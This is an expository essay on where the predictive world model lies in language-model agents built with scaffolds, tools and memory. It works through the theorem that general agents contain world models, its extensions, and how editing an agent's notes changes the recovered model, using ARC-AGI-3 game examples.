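# Where the world model sits in language-model agents with tools and memory

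## What are a scaffolded language-model agent and a world model?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a trained language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies its prompts, stores its notes, runs the programs it selects and calls it again with the results. The model and its scaffold together make a scaffolded agent. Such agents now write software, search the web and play games that come without instructions.

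For planning, a world model is whatever lets an agent predict how its environment will change when it acts. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under some idealised assumptions about the environment, an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have one. In a scaffolded agent, though, the world model could be in any of several parts.

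### One turn of an unfamiliar game

The small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) illustrate these parts. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. No text explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that random play occasionally clears it.

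ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes how the model played these games. One scaffold gave Astra a sandbox, a sealed-off space in which it could run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program called maze_solver.py to find routes. It later added patrol_solver.py to model the patrols, and it used sync_state.py to check its predictions against what it observed. It also kept notes from turn to turn. A turn of such a game goes roughly as follows, with the details invented for illustration.

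The scaffold first assembles the context, the text and reasoning state that the network processes at a given moment. The context contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the latest grid and the agent's notes, which the scaffold loads from a file. Suppose the notes give the player's position and record that patrols move one cell per turn. The network uses its weights, the many numerical parameters that training produced, to compute its output from this context. The weights stay the same throughout the game.

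The network's first output is a request to run patrol_solver.py and return the patrol's position three turns ahead. A request like this, in a fixed format that software can recognise, is a tool call. The network executes nothing itself, so the scaffold runs the program, adds the answer to the context and calls the network again. The network then picks a move, such as a step to the right, and the scaffold passes it to the game. Under the benchmark's rules, the move counts as an action, but reasoning and tool calls don't.

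The agent receives a new grid. It runs sync_state.py, which compares the grid with the predicted one and shows that the patrol moved two cells instead of one. The network issues further tool calls to correct the line in the notes and to change patrol_solver.py. These files are external memory, which persists outside the context and which the scaffold can load again later. Then the next turn begins. This repetition is the control loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes it as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The scaffold usually also limits the number of steps and the cost, since an agent that gets stuck could otherwise continue indefinitely.

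### Three places where information can lie

After that turn, the fact that patrols move two cells is stored in a text file and a program, and it stays in the context for as long as the scaffold keeps the exchange there. The weights hold more general knowledge, such as how mazes tend to work and how to write Python. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, similarly divides a language model's memory into the parameters, the working memory of the context window, and explicit storage outside the network.

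Even people who design a test to be new cannot easily know in advance what a model's weights contain. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for the number codes in one of the foundation's earlier puzzle sets, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzle set nor the code. The foundation concluded that the model's training had covered such puzzles well. An agent that seems to discover a rule during play may therefore have been trained on something close to it.

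Zhou and colleagues point out that each call to a language model begins with a fresh context, so the scaffold has to rebuild any continuity between calls. How it does so affects what information the network can use. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a scaffold that discarded all of GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every game action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to figure out the game again each time. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

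External memory lasts longer and can be inspected. Some forms of it leave more of the computation to the network than others. A note that patrols move two cells has no effect until the network reads it and applies it correctly. A program that computes the patrol's position applies the rule itself, so the network only has to copy the result.

The phrase "in the network" blurs the distinction between weights and context. As a network processes its context, it computes intermediate values called activations, and the software stores some of them in key-value caches to avoid recomputing them. Activations are internal to the network but depend on the text the scaffold has just supplied. Surveys classify activations differently. *Learning to Remember* (2026) puts both weights and activation caches under "parametric memory", while noting that the caches usually last no longer than a session. *Memory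 in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates parameters from hidden states, which it labels "latent memory".

If the activations encode the patrol rule only because the notes have just entered the context, deleting the notes removes the rule. A rule encoded in the weights survives the deletion and is available to the next agent that uses the same network, even if that agent starts with an empty folder. Someone who reports finding a world model "in the network" could mean either.

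### Policy, transition function and world model

Richens and colleagues define the predictive sense of "world model" exactly, using two simpler notions. An environment has states and actions, and its transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, whereas in a card game many would be between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far and a goal to the next action.

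A world model is then any approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error stays within some bound ε:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

An ε of 1 would permit any guess, so the bound is useful only if it is small. The definition doesn't specify what form the approximation takes. A grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours allows far too many pictures to list in a table, so any usable model of the maze game has to consist of rules, like the one about patrols. Such a rule could be a sentence in the notes, a line of code or a pattern in the activations.

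A policy outputs one choice for the situation at hand. A world model outputs consequences, including those of moves the policy would never make, and an agent can use it to compare plans before trying any of them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows how closely the two are related by writing both as predictions from the same record. Let h be the history of observations and actions, g the task, a the next action and o′ the observation that follows. Then

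p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) · p(o′ | h, a, g)

The factor π is the policy, and the other factor predicts what the agent will observe after it takes the action. Suppose a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in transcripts where actions and observations alternate. Through this single training objective, it learns a policy by predicting the actions and learns the effects of actions by predicting the observations.

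This gives some reason to expect that the weights contain a predictive world model to some degree. The reason is weaker than it may look because most training text does not record someone acting and observing. Zhu also cautions that a network can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the effects of actions, and that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions after unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

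### The sense used in interpretability

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often use "world model" in a different sense, to mean a representation of the world's current state within a network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this usage precisely, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. A network receives a camera image of the living room and outputs motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its intermediate activations to a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

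Let w be the state of the room, α the camera, f₁ the first part of the network's calculation, and g the simple function that reads the activations. Let φ be the function, also simple, that maps the real room to the floor plan. The definition requires that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least to a good approximation. Without the simplicity requirement, the definition would be empty, because an elaborate enough g could work out the floor plan by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

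Some matches are still trivial, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the same description directly from the input. Many findings could fail this condition, because statistics of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations. A map of the world inside a language model may therefore have been in its data from the start. A world model is "emergent" if the output does not already contain it in an equally simple form. For example, a model of the robot's position would not be emergent if the network's task were to report that position.

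A network may contain a representation without using it. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" when it has a predictable effect on some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and the network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A world model may also be "local", meaning that it operates only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

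The "learned" condition is especially hard to apply to scaffolded agents. During one game, Astra wrote the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Once the scaffold loads that note into the context, a researcher may well be able to read the player's position from the activations. But if the position can be read just as easily from the input, the finding is evidence about the note rather than about a learned world model.

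A system can have a "world model" in either sense without having one in the other. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network could meet their definition by representing where everything is without being able to predict what a key press will do. They also discuss a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and they decline to say that it has a model of the game. That table meets the definition that Richens and colleagues use, because it reproduces the transition function exactly. Astra's notes contain both kinds of information. The line about turn 5 describes a state, and the entry "9−=(39,4)" links an operation to the grid position of the control that performs it, which is a small piece of a transition function. "State representation" is the clearer name for what Li and colleagues define, and it leaves "world model" free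 for the predictive sense.

### From weights to context to scaffold

Where an agent's predictive model is likely to be depends partly on how developers build the agent, and Zhou and colleagues trace how their methods have changed. In the early period of modern language models, developers treated capability almost entirely as a property of the weights, so they improved a system by training a larger or better network. Even to correct a single fact, such as who currently heads a government, they had to retrain or edit the network, which risked damaging its other abilities.

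Researchers then turned to the context. Worked examples in the prompt, instructions to reason step by step, and retrieved documents all changed what a network could do while its weights stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues describe the gain using an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, that a shopping list turns a hard problem of recall into an easy one of recognition. Similarly, a network given a fact in the prompt doesn't have to produce it from its weights. But contexts are finite, networks tend to overlook material in the middle of long ones, and the contents are lost when the session ends.

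Developers therefore began to put more into the scaffold. Early projects such as Auto-GPT wrapped a language model in a loop with persistent memory and web access, and later coding agents added files, test suites and version control. In InfiAgent, one of the designs the review covers, the file system is the only authoritative record of the task. At each step the network receives a snapshot of the workspace and a few recent actions instead of the full history. Zhou and colleagues conclude that capability in current agents is spread across the network and the structures around it. Their review describes how people build these systems and does not measure how much each part contributes, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the network alone can predict everything the agent can.

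Suppose the agent in the maze game predicts patrols well enough to clear level after level. Its network may have learned a suitable model of patrols in training. It may instead be inferring the rule from the grids in its context, or copying answers from a program that it wrote forty turns earlier and could not now reproduce. The moves could be identical in all three cases, so we may not be able to tell from them which part of the system contains the world model, if the system has one.

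## What does the necessity theorem prove?

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that agents acquire a world model once they are competent at enough goals, even if nobody built one into them. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model and keep reacting to what it senses. Many later systems seem to support Brooks, since they handle a wide range of tasks without a built-in model. An agent's ordinary moves in a game may reveal little about whether it has acquired one, but its choices between carefully constructed goals reveal a great deal.

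### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The environment must be stationary, meaning its transition function never changes, and communicating, meaning that from any state some sequence of actions has a chance of reaching any other. The agent must also see the whole state at every step. An environment in which a broken vase stays broken is not communicating. In the maze game of the previous section, the agent does not see the whole state if the grid doesn't show which way a patrol is about to move.

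A basic goal specifies a set of desired states, possibly paired with actions, and whether the agent must reach one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several such sub-goals in order, and their number is the goal depth. Sequences can also be joined by "or", so that completing any one of them is enough.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a fixed series of actions, each of which must produce the right result. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for an engineer, and if engineers are hard to find, it should attempt the repair. The proof relies on the fact that a robot that reliably picks the better option must be sensitive to how likely each one is to succeed.

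The agent itself is a policy, which Richens and colleagues assume to be deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. They measure its competence against the best possible policy for each goal. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to goal depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy achieves the goal)

This regret bound is relative to the best policy's success rate, so hard goals don't count against the agent. If the best policy could repair the machine or find an engineer only half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 would need to succeed at least 45% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture, and they don't require it to have consistent preferences or to maximise anything.

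### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, fully determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pressing a key in some state opens a door with probability 0.3, and that the agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 on goals of depth 50. An estimate of that probability from the agent's choices is then off by at most √(0.42 / 44.1), or about 0.10, so it lies between about 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent's failure rate is also at most 0.1 at depth 500, the error is at most about 0.03, and the estimate lies between about 0.27 and 0.33.

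Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best achievable chance at each goal, but if it maintains that level up to depth 421, the error for the door is again at most 0.10. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot have even modest success at very long goals without an accurate model. It also follows that if nobody can learn how an environment behaves, no agent can be sure of meeting the bound on long goals there.

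The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 50 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. An agent can therefore meet the regret bound while ignoring unlikely transitions, including ones that would matter a great deal if they happened.

When an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero and the bound allows no error. This is because betting against a certain outcome always fails, and an agent with a failure rate below 1 never chooses an option that is sure to fail when a good one is available. Someone who already knew that a game was deterministic could therefore recover each of its transitions from a single shallow goal.

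### Extracting a probability from the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by giving a procedure that recovers the transition function from the policy. The procedure works on one transition at a time, finding the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

The procedure gives the agent a goal made of two options joined by "or". Both options require the agent to go to s, take action a and see where it lands, N times. A trial succeeds if the agent lands in s′. Under one option the agent must begin by taking action a and then have at most r successes, and under the other it must begin with a different action b and then have more than r successes. The opening action serves only to commit the agent to one of the options.

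The agent cannot influence the outcome of any trial, because P is a fact about the environment. It will always get back to s if it keeps trying, because the environment is communicating and the goal has no time limit. The best achievable chance for each option is therefore the binomial probability that N independent trials, each succeeding with probability P, produce at most r successes or more than r.

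With 10 trials and P = 0.7, the chances around the middle are as follows.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent opens with b for every r up to 6 and with a from 7 onwards. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, which always lies close to N times P, so dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because an agent in an environment where P was 0.73 would also switch at 7. With more trials, the steps between possible estimates are smaller.

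An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound lets it take the worse option only if that option's chance is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.1, the agent in the example must take the better option, because 0.38 is far less than nine tenths of 0.62. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at r = 8 instead of r = 7, which would give an estimate of 0.8. Richens and colleagues derive the bound in Theorem 1 from how far such a switch can be from the median.

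Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for taking a in s and one for the result, and the opening action adds one more. N trials therefore require a goal depth of 2N + 1, which explains the factor of 2 and the n − 1 in the bound.

The procedure needs only the agent's first action for each value of r, so nobody has to watch the agent carry out the trials. A binary search reduces the number of values to check, and repeating the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′ recovers the whole transition function. The theorem assumes that the agent meets the regret bound on every goal of depth n, but the proof uses this assumption only for these either-or goals, of which there are about N for each transition.

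Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the goals combine a very large number of sequences. "At most 7 successes in 10 trials" covers 968 different sequences of successes and failures, and "more than 7" covers another 56. Few people would give an agent such a task for its own sake, so good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent meets the theorem's premise.

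### Agents that don't need a model

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1. That could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined the case separately. They prove in Theorem 2 that when an optimal agent's goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action, its policy doesn't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

An agent can be optimal at such goals if it knows only which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. If one key opens the door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the agent should press the first, and it should do the same if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the effects are, so any list of best actions is consistent with any probability. Theorem 2 shows that a short-sighted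 agent's competence is no evidence that it has a model, but not that it lacks one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise the theorem as the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But a rule that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem's conditions, and it's hard to see what such a rule models. Nayebi's explanation is that constant rules can be good enough for immediate control but fail when an agent must coordinate many steps.

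The variety of an agent's goals matters as well as their depth, because an agent can plan far ahead for a single goal and still reveal very little about how its environment works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, when an agent optimally pursues one fixed reward over time, learning its policy provides S · log₂ A bits of information about an environment with S states and A actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, the amount needed to specify one of five actions in each state. The environment's transition function has 2,000 entries, each a probability from 0 to 1.

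For agents that handle more than one goal but not all, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a partial result. An agent that performs well on tasks involving only the actions its situation allows encodes a partial world model covering those actions. This is probably the more relevant version for agents that specialise, as most useful ones do.

### The experiment with 20 states

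The regret bound in Theorem 1 is strict because it covers the agent's worst goal. An agent that does well on almost everything but fails completely on one kind of goal has δ = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Richens and colleagues tested whether extraction still works for such an agent.

The researchers randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For extraction, they used a simpler kind of either-or goal that compares runs, such as a choice between getting one success and getting several failures in a row.

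Suppose P is 0.3. Three failures in a row have a chance of 0.34, so an optimal agent prefers them to a single success. Four failures in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so it switches to the single success. Those two choices imply that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, but extraction still worked. For the most experienced agents, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For the least experienced agents, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and never fell below 0.155. Richens and colleagues also compared agents by the greatest depth at which their average regret stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem.

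The error remaining at the plateau of 0.031 was probably almost all in what the agents had learned, with very little added by the extraction procedure. With 10,000 random steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

The experiment is less informative about whether competence produces a model, because these agents had one from the start. Each stored an explicit estimate of the transition function and used it to compare the relevant probabilities when answering a query. The extraction procedure used only the answers, so the experiment does test that procedure. But Richens and colleagues did not apply it to an agent trained without a model, which is the kind of agent Brooks's proposal concerns.

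Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that assumes only low average regret over the either-or goals. The average error is then at most roughly

t / √N + δ̄ / c

where δ̄ is the average regret and N the number of trials. The numbers t and c depend on how far from a coin flip a choice must be before it counts as informative. Since c is always below 1, this limit never falls below δ̄, however many trials the goals involve. That is a real difference from Theorem 1, in which enough depth compensates for any failure rate short of 1. An agent with a low average may be hopeless about a few transitions, and deeper goals don't fix that.

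### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually choose their outputs with some randomness, and they can rarely observe their whole environment. Both conditions violate the assumptions of Theorem 1. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases, though with some drawbacks.

An agent can avoid committing itself by choosing at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r". It succeeds half the time whatever P is, and since no policy can succeed with probability above 1, its failure rate on these goals is at most one half. But its choices contain no information about the environment, so Cifuentes's result requires δ to be below one half.

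Below that limit, the agent must favor the better option whenever the gap between the two options is large enough. In the example with 10 trials and P = 0.7, a random agent with δ = 0.1 must choose "more than 6" at least 78% of the time when r is 6, and "at most 7" at least 74% of the time when r is 7. Extraction then locates the value of r at which the agent's more probable choice changes. The estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.18 with 25 trials, compared with 0.10 from Theorem 1. With 250 trials, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.03.

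Cifuentes also proves a more surprising result, that the same guarantee holds when the agent receives only partial observations. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must still encode the transition function.

This is because the goals are still about the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually arrive in s and take action a as many times as the goal requires, without ever recognising s. Moving at random is therefore an optimal way to carry out the trials, and only the opening choice between the two options takes any knowledge. As Cifuentes notes, such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

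I find it hard to avoid the conclusion

 that these goals test knowledge of probabilities far more than skill at getting around. Cifuentes himself remarks that random movement is optimal only because slowness costs nothing. If goals rewarded speed as well as success, his result might no longer hold. Real agents do face such costs, since a scaffold usually limits the number of steps.

The result also depends on stating goals in terms of true states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes and all states look alike, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the transition function. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of an environment can still be recovered in less extreme cases.

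Nayebi works on that version of the problem, using agents that bet on future observations, such as whether a certain picture will appear after a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals only which outcome is more likely, so an agent would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with a probability of 0.9. Nayebi shows that we can recover the probability if the agent must also choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. The odds at which the agent switches to the lottery give the event's probability.

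He also derives a requirement for memory. Suppose the maze game shows the same grid at two moments, but a patrol is moving left in one and right in the other. An agent that retains nothing to tell them apart must bet the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. So an agent needs some record of what came before to achieve low regret on such bets.

### What it means for an agent to contain a model

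Richens and colleagues prove that a model is "encoded" in the policy, meaning that a fixed procedure can compute the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. They say this doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or that it uses one to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows in a philosophical sense. An agent that looked up the right opening action for every either-or goal in a table would also satisfy the theorem. Because the procedure uses only the agent's choices, it can't identify which component of a scaffolded agent holds the model.

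The recovered model describes the true environment, which may differ from what the agent "believes" about it. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover the agent's own model if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by the standards of that model. The procedure returns numbers in either case, so anyone using it has to decide which assumption is justified.

A transition function also leaves some things out, such as what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. If the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and harm an equal number of others. Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition function cannot in general settle such questions. Richens and colleagues add that it usually cannot show which of two variables in the same state causes the other.

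Finally, extraction can miss knowledge that an agent has. A system might predict its environment very well but plan badly, and so choose the wrong option. It would fail the regret bound, so the theorem would give no guarantee about it. Richens and colleagues note that examining the network's activations directly might still reveal its world model.

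## Does the theorem say where in the system the model sits?

For a scaffolded agent, the theorem does not say where the model sits. Extraction uses only an agent's choices, so two agents that always choose alike yield the same recovered model, however different their internal workings. Richens and colleagues count this as a strength. Their procedure works even when the weights are private, and it needs no adjustment for a new architecture, whereas researchers who read a model from a network's activations may have to start again when the network changes.

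Later versions of the theorem can't locate the model either, because their evidence still consists entirely of the agent's choices. Cifuentes describes the procedure as querying the agent "as a black box" and proves that, for a deterministic agent, goals that compare two runs are enough, like those in the 20-state experiment. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. Nayebi handles an agent that chooses at random by adding up the probabilities with which it picks the first option on each goal. Both results make the theorem's premise easier to meet.

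The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes an infinite table of precomputed responses that imitates an agent in every possible situation. The post sets this case aside because real machine-learning models have limited memory. That argument is reasonable for networks but weaker for an agent that can also consult a large database.

### What a scaffolded agent's policy depends on

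In a scaffolded agent, the next action depends on three things besides the history h and the goal g:

action = F(W, M, T, h, g)

W is the network's weights. M is the agent's memory, which includes its notes, its files and any earlier text the scaffold keeps in the context. T is the tools, including any programs the agent has written for itself. F is the control loop that combines them. The regret bound applies to the actions, so it constrains F as a whole, but not W, M or T separately.

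Developers can therefore arrange the parts in different ways and still satisfy the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained to simulate seven kinds of software environment, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. It then explores both keeping such a model separate from the agent and combining the two. If both kinds of agent met the regret bound, the extraction procedure would work equally well on each.

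The formula also implies that a researcher would have to hold M fixed while questioning the agent. With 10 trials per goal, a binary search needs up to four questions for each of the 2,000 transition probabilities in the 20-state environment, or up to 8,000 in total. If the agent takes notes while answering, M changes, and later answers come from a different policy than earlier ones. The scaffold would therefore have to restore the files before every question.

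Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It uses resets to recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly, and shows that slightly inexact resets add only a small, bounded error. Resetting only the environment would not be enough, because if a game returned to its first level while the agent's notes stayed on disk, the agent would be different even though the history was the same.

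### What happens when someone edits a file

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers come from the binomial formula rather than an experiment. A network can plan in general, so given the relevant probabilities, it can work out which of two options is more likely to succeed. Its weights contain no information about one particular door. A file contains the line "the door opens with probability 0.7", and the scaffold loads that line whenever a goal involves the door.

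A researcher runs the extraction test on the door with 10 trials, counting each opening as a success. The researcher repeats the test after changing the number in the file to 0.2, and again after deleting the file. Without the file, the network uses a default of 0.5.

| File | Chance just before the switch | Chance at the switch | Agent switches at | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0.7 | at most 6: 0.35 | at most 7: 0.62 | r = 7 | 0.7 |
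| Contains 0.2 | at most 1: 0.38 | at most 2: 0.68 | r = 2 | 0.2 |
| Deleted | at most 4: 0.38 | at most 5: 0.62 | r = 5 | 0.5 |

The weights are the same in every row. The recovered model follows the file, or the default when there is no file.

Suppose the door's true opening rate is 70%. Then the agent with the original file is optimal on these goals, and the theorem applies to it. After the edit, the agent bets on "at most 2 openings" when r is 2, which succeeds with probability 0.0016, compared with 0.998 for the other bet. No useful regret bound covers such an agent, so the estimate of 0.2 describes only the agent's own model. After the deletion, the agent's worst choice comes at r = 5, where it picks a bet with a 0.15 chance of success over one with a 0.85 chance. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore about 0.82. At that failure rate, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.34,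 and the actual error is 0.2.

The edit doesn't just break a competent agent, because it also makes the agent competent in a different game. Suppose a second game is identical except that the door opens 20% of the time. There the agent with the edited file is optimal and the agent with the original file does badly. Each agent is competent in its own game and contains an accurate model of it. The two models differ although the weights are the same, so the weights alone can't determine which model the agent has.

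The network still matters in this example, because the number in the file would be useless if the network could not compare binomial probabilities. The weights supply a general ability to use transition probabilities, and the file supplies the probability itself.

It is also unclear who or what learned the model, if anything did. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, but their proof shows only that the agent's policy determines one. That would be true even if a developer had typed 0.7 into the file. Similarly, the agents in their experiment would give the same answers if their stored table were moved to a text file, as long as they still read it correctly.

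### From the policy to the activations

Richens and colleagues end their paper by inferring that a world model "must be encoded in the activations" of any sufficiently general and capable agent, because the policy is a function of those activations.

The inference holds for a network working alone. The network computes each choice from its activations, so if the choices determine the transition probabilities, the activations must too. The activations depend only on the weights and the input, and the input for an extraction question consists of a starting state and a goal. Neither contains the probability the researcher wants. If the prompt contains nothing else about the environment, that information must have come from the weights.

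Even then, the conclusion applies to the activations from all the questions taken together. For each question, the network chooses between two options, which takes one bit of information. The argument doesn't imply that the network ever represents the whole transition function at once, or that a researcher could find it by examining a single answer.

With a scaffold, the activations may contain the relevant number only because the scaffold has just loaded it. While the network answers a question about the door, its activations must carry the 0.7 or something computed from it, and the scaffold can load a different line for the next question. A researcher who recorded the activations for all 8,000 questions could reconstruct the table, but the network would still need the table to answer the next question.

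The activations can contain even less if a tool does the planning. Suppose a program reads the table, compares the two options and returns the name of an action. The network only has to copy that name, so its activations never need to contain a transition probability. The choices collected over many questions still determine the model, because the procedure uses nothing else. The activations determine it too, but only in the weak sense that the network produces each choice.

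Even that sense no longer applies if the scaffold sends the program's output straight to the environment. For example, a network might launch a script that plays the game without calling the network between moves. The policy during those moves is not a function of the network's activations, so the premise of the inference is false.

The usual causal test, altering an activation and watching the output, would not show where the model sits either. Suppose a researcher finds the activations that encode 0.7 and alters them to encode 0.2. The agent then switches at r = 2, as it does when someone edits the file. This shows that the network uses the number, but the result would be the same whether the number came from the weights or the file.

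Richens and colleagues raise a related problem about probes, the small functions that researchers train to read information from activations. Because a researcher supplies part of the answer during training, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together. The same ambiguity arises between a network and the files it reads.

### What frozen weights can contain

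Information theory gives a more precise account of what each part could contribute. The calculation below applies a standard identity as an illustration and is not a published result about the theorem.

Let E be the environment, picked at random from some class of possible environments. Zhu describes agents in similar terms. Homes and offices, for example, share a common structure but differ in their particulars, and the agent has to infer the particulars from what it observes. Let W, M and T be the weights, memory and tools as before. The mutual information I(E; X) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about E. A bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The chain rule for mutual information gives

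I(E; W, M, T) = I(E; W) + I(E; M | W) + I(E; T | W, M)

The left side is all the information the system contains about its environment. On the right, I(E; W) is the information in the weights alone, I(E; M | W) is what the memory adds once the weights are known, and I(E; T | W, M) is what the tools add once both are known.

The theorem constrains the left side. Suppose the class contains two equally likely games, one in which the door opens with probability 0.2 and one in which it opens with probability 0.7. Identifying the game takes one bit. If an agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 up to depth 9, the error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.21 in the first game and 0.24 in the second. Both are smaller than 0.25, half the distance between the two values, so the estimate always identifies the game. The estimate depends only on the policy, and the policy depends only on W,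 M and T, so those three together must contain the whole bit. The theorem does not determine how the bit is divided among the terms on the right.

An additional assumption about timing does constrain that division. Suppose the weights W were frozen before the environment E was picked independently from a fixed class. Then W and E are independent, so I(E; W) = 0. If the agent is competent in whichever game it gets, the bit must come from the other two terms.

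The weights can still contain everything that the games have in common. They might encode that there are two kinds of door, that both are equally likely, and that trying a door several times helps to tell them apart. A network with this knowledge needs only a one-bit note in memory, whereas one without it may need an estimate of an unknown number between 0 and 1. But however much the network is trained on the class, its frozen weights can't encode which of the two games the agent is playing.

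Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result about memory. Their agent must perform well in several environments without being told which one it is in. It uses one fixed rule that maps its memory and the goal to an action. Suppose two mazes contain the same fork, and the agent should turn left in one and right in the other. As in Nayebi's argument about identical grids, an agent whose memory is the same in both mazes must turn the wrong way in one of them.

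Their bound gives a minimum difference between the memories. Suppose any nearly optimal player reaches the fork on move ten with probability at least 0.9, rewards lose 1% of their value with each move, and a wrong turn reduces the reward by one unit. If an agent scores within 0.05 of the best possible in both mazes, the probability distributions of its memory at the fork in the two mazes must differ by at least 0.88, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

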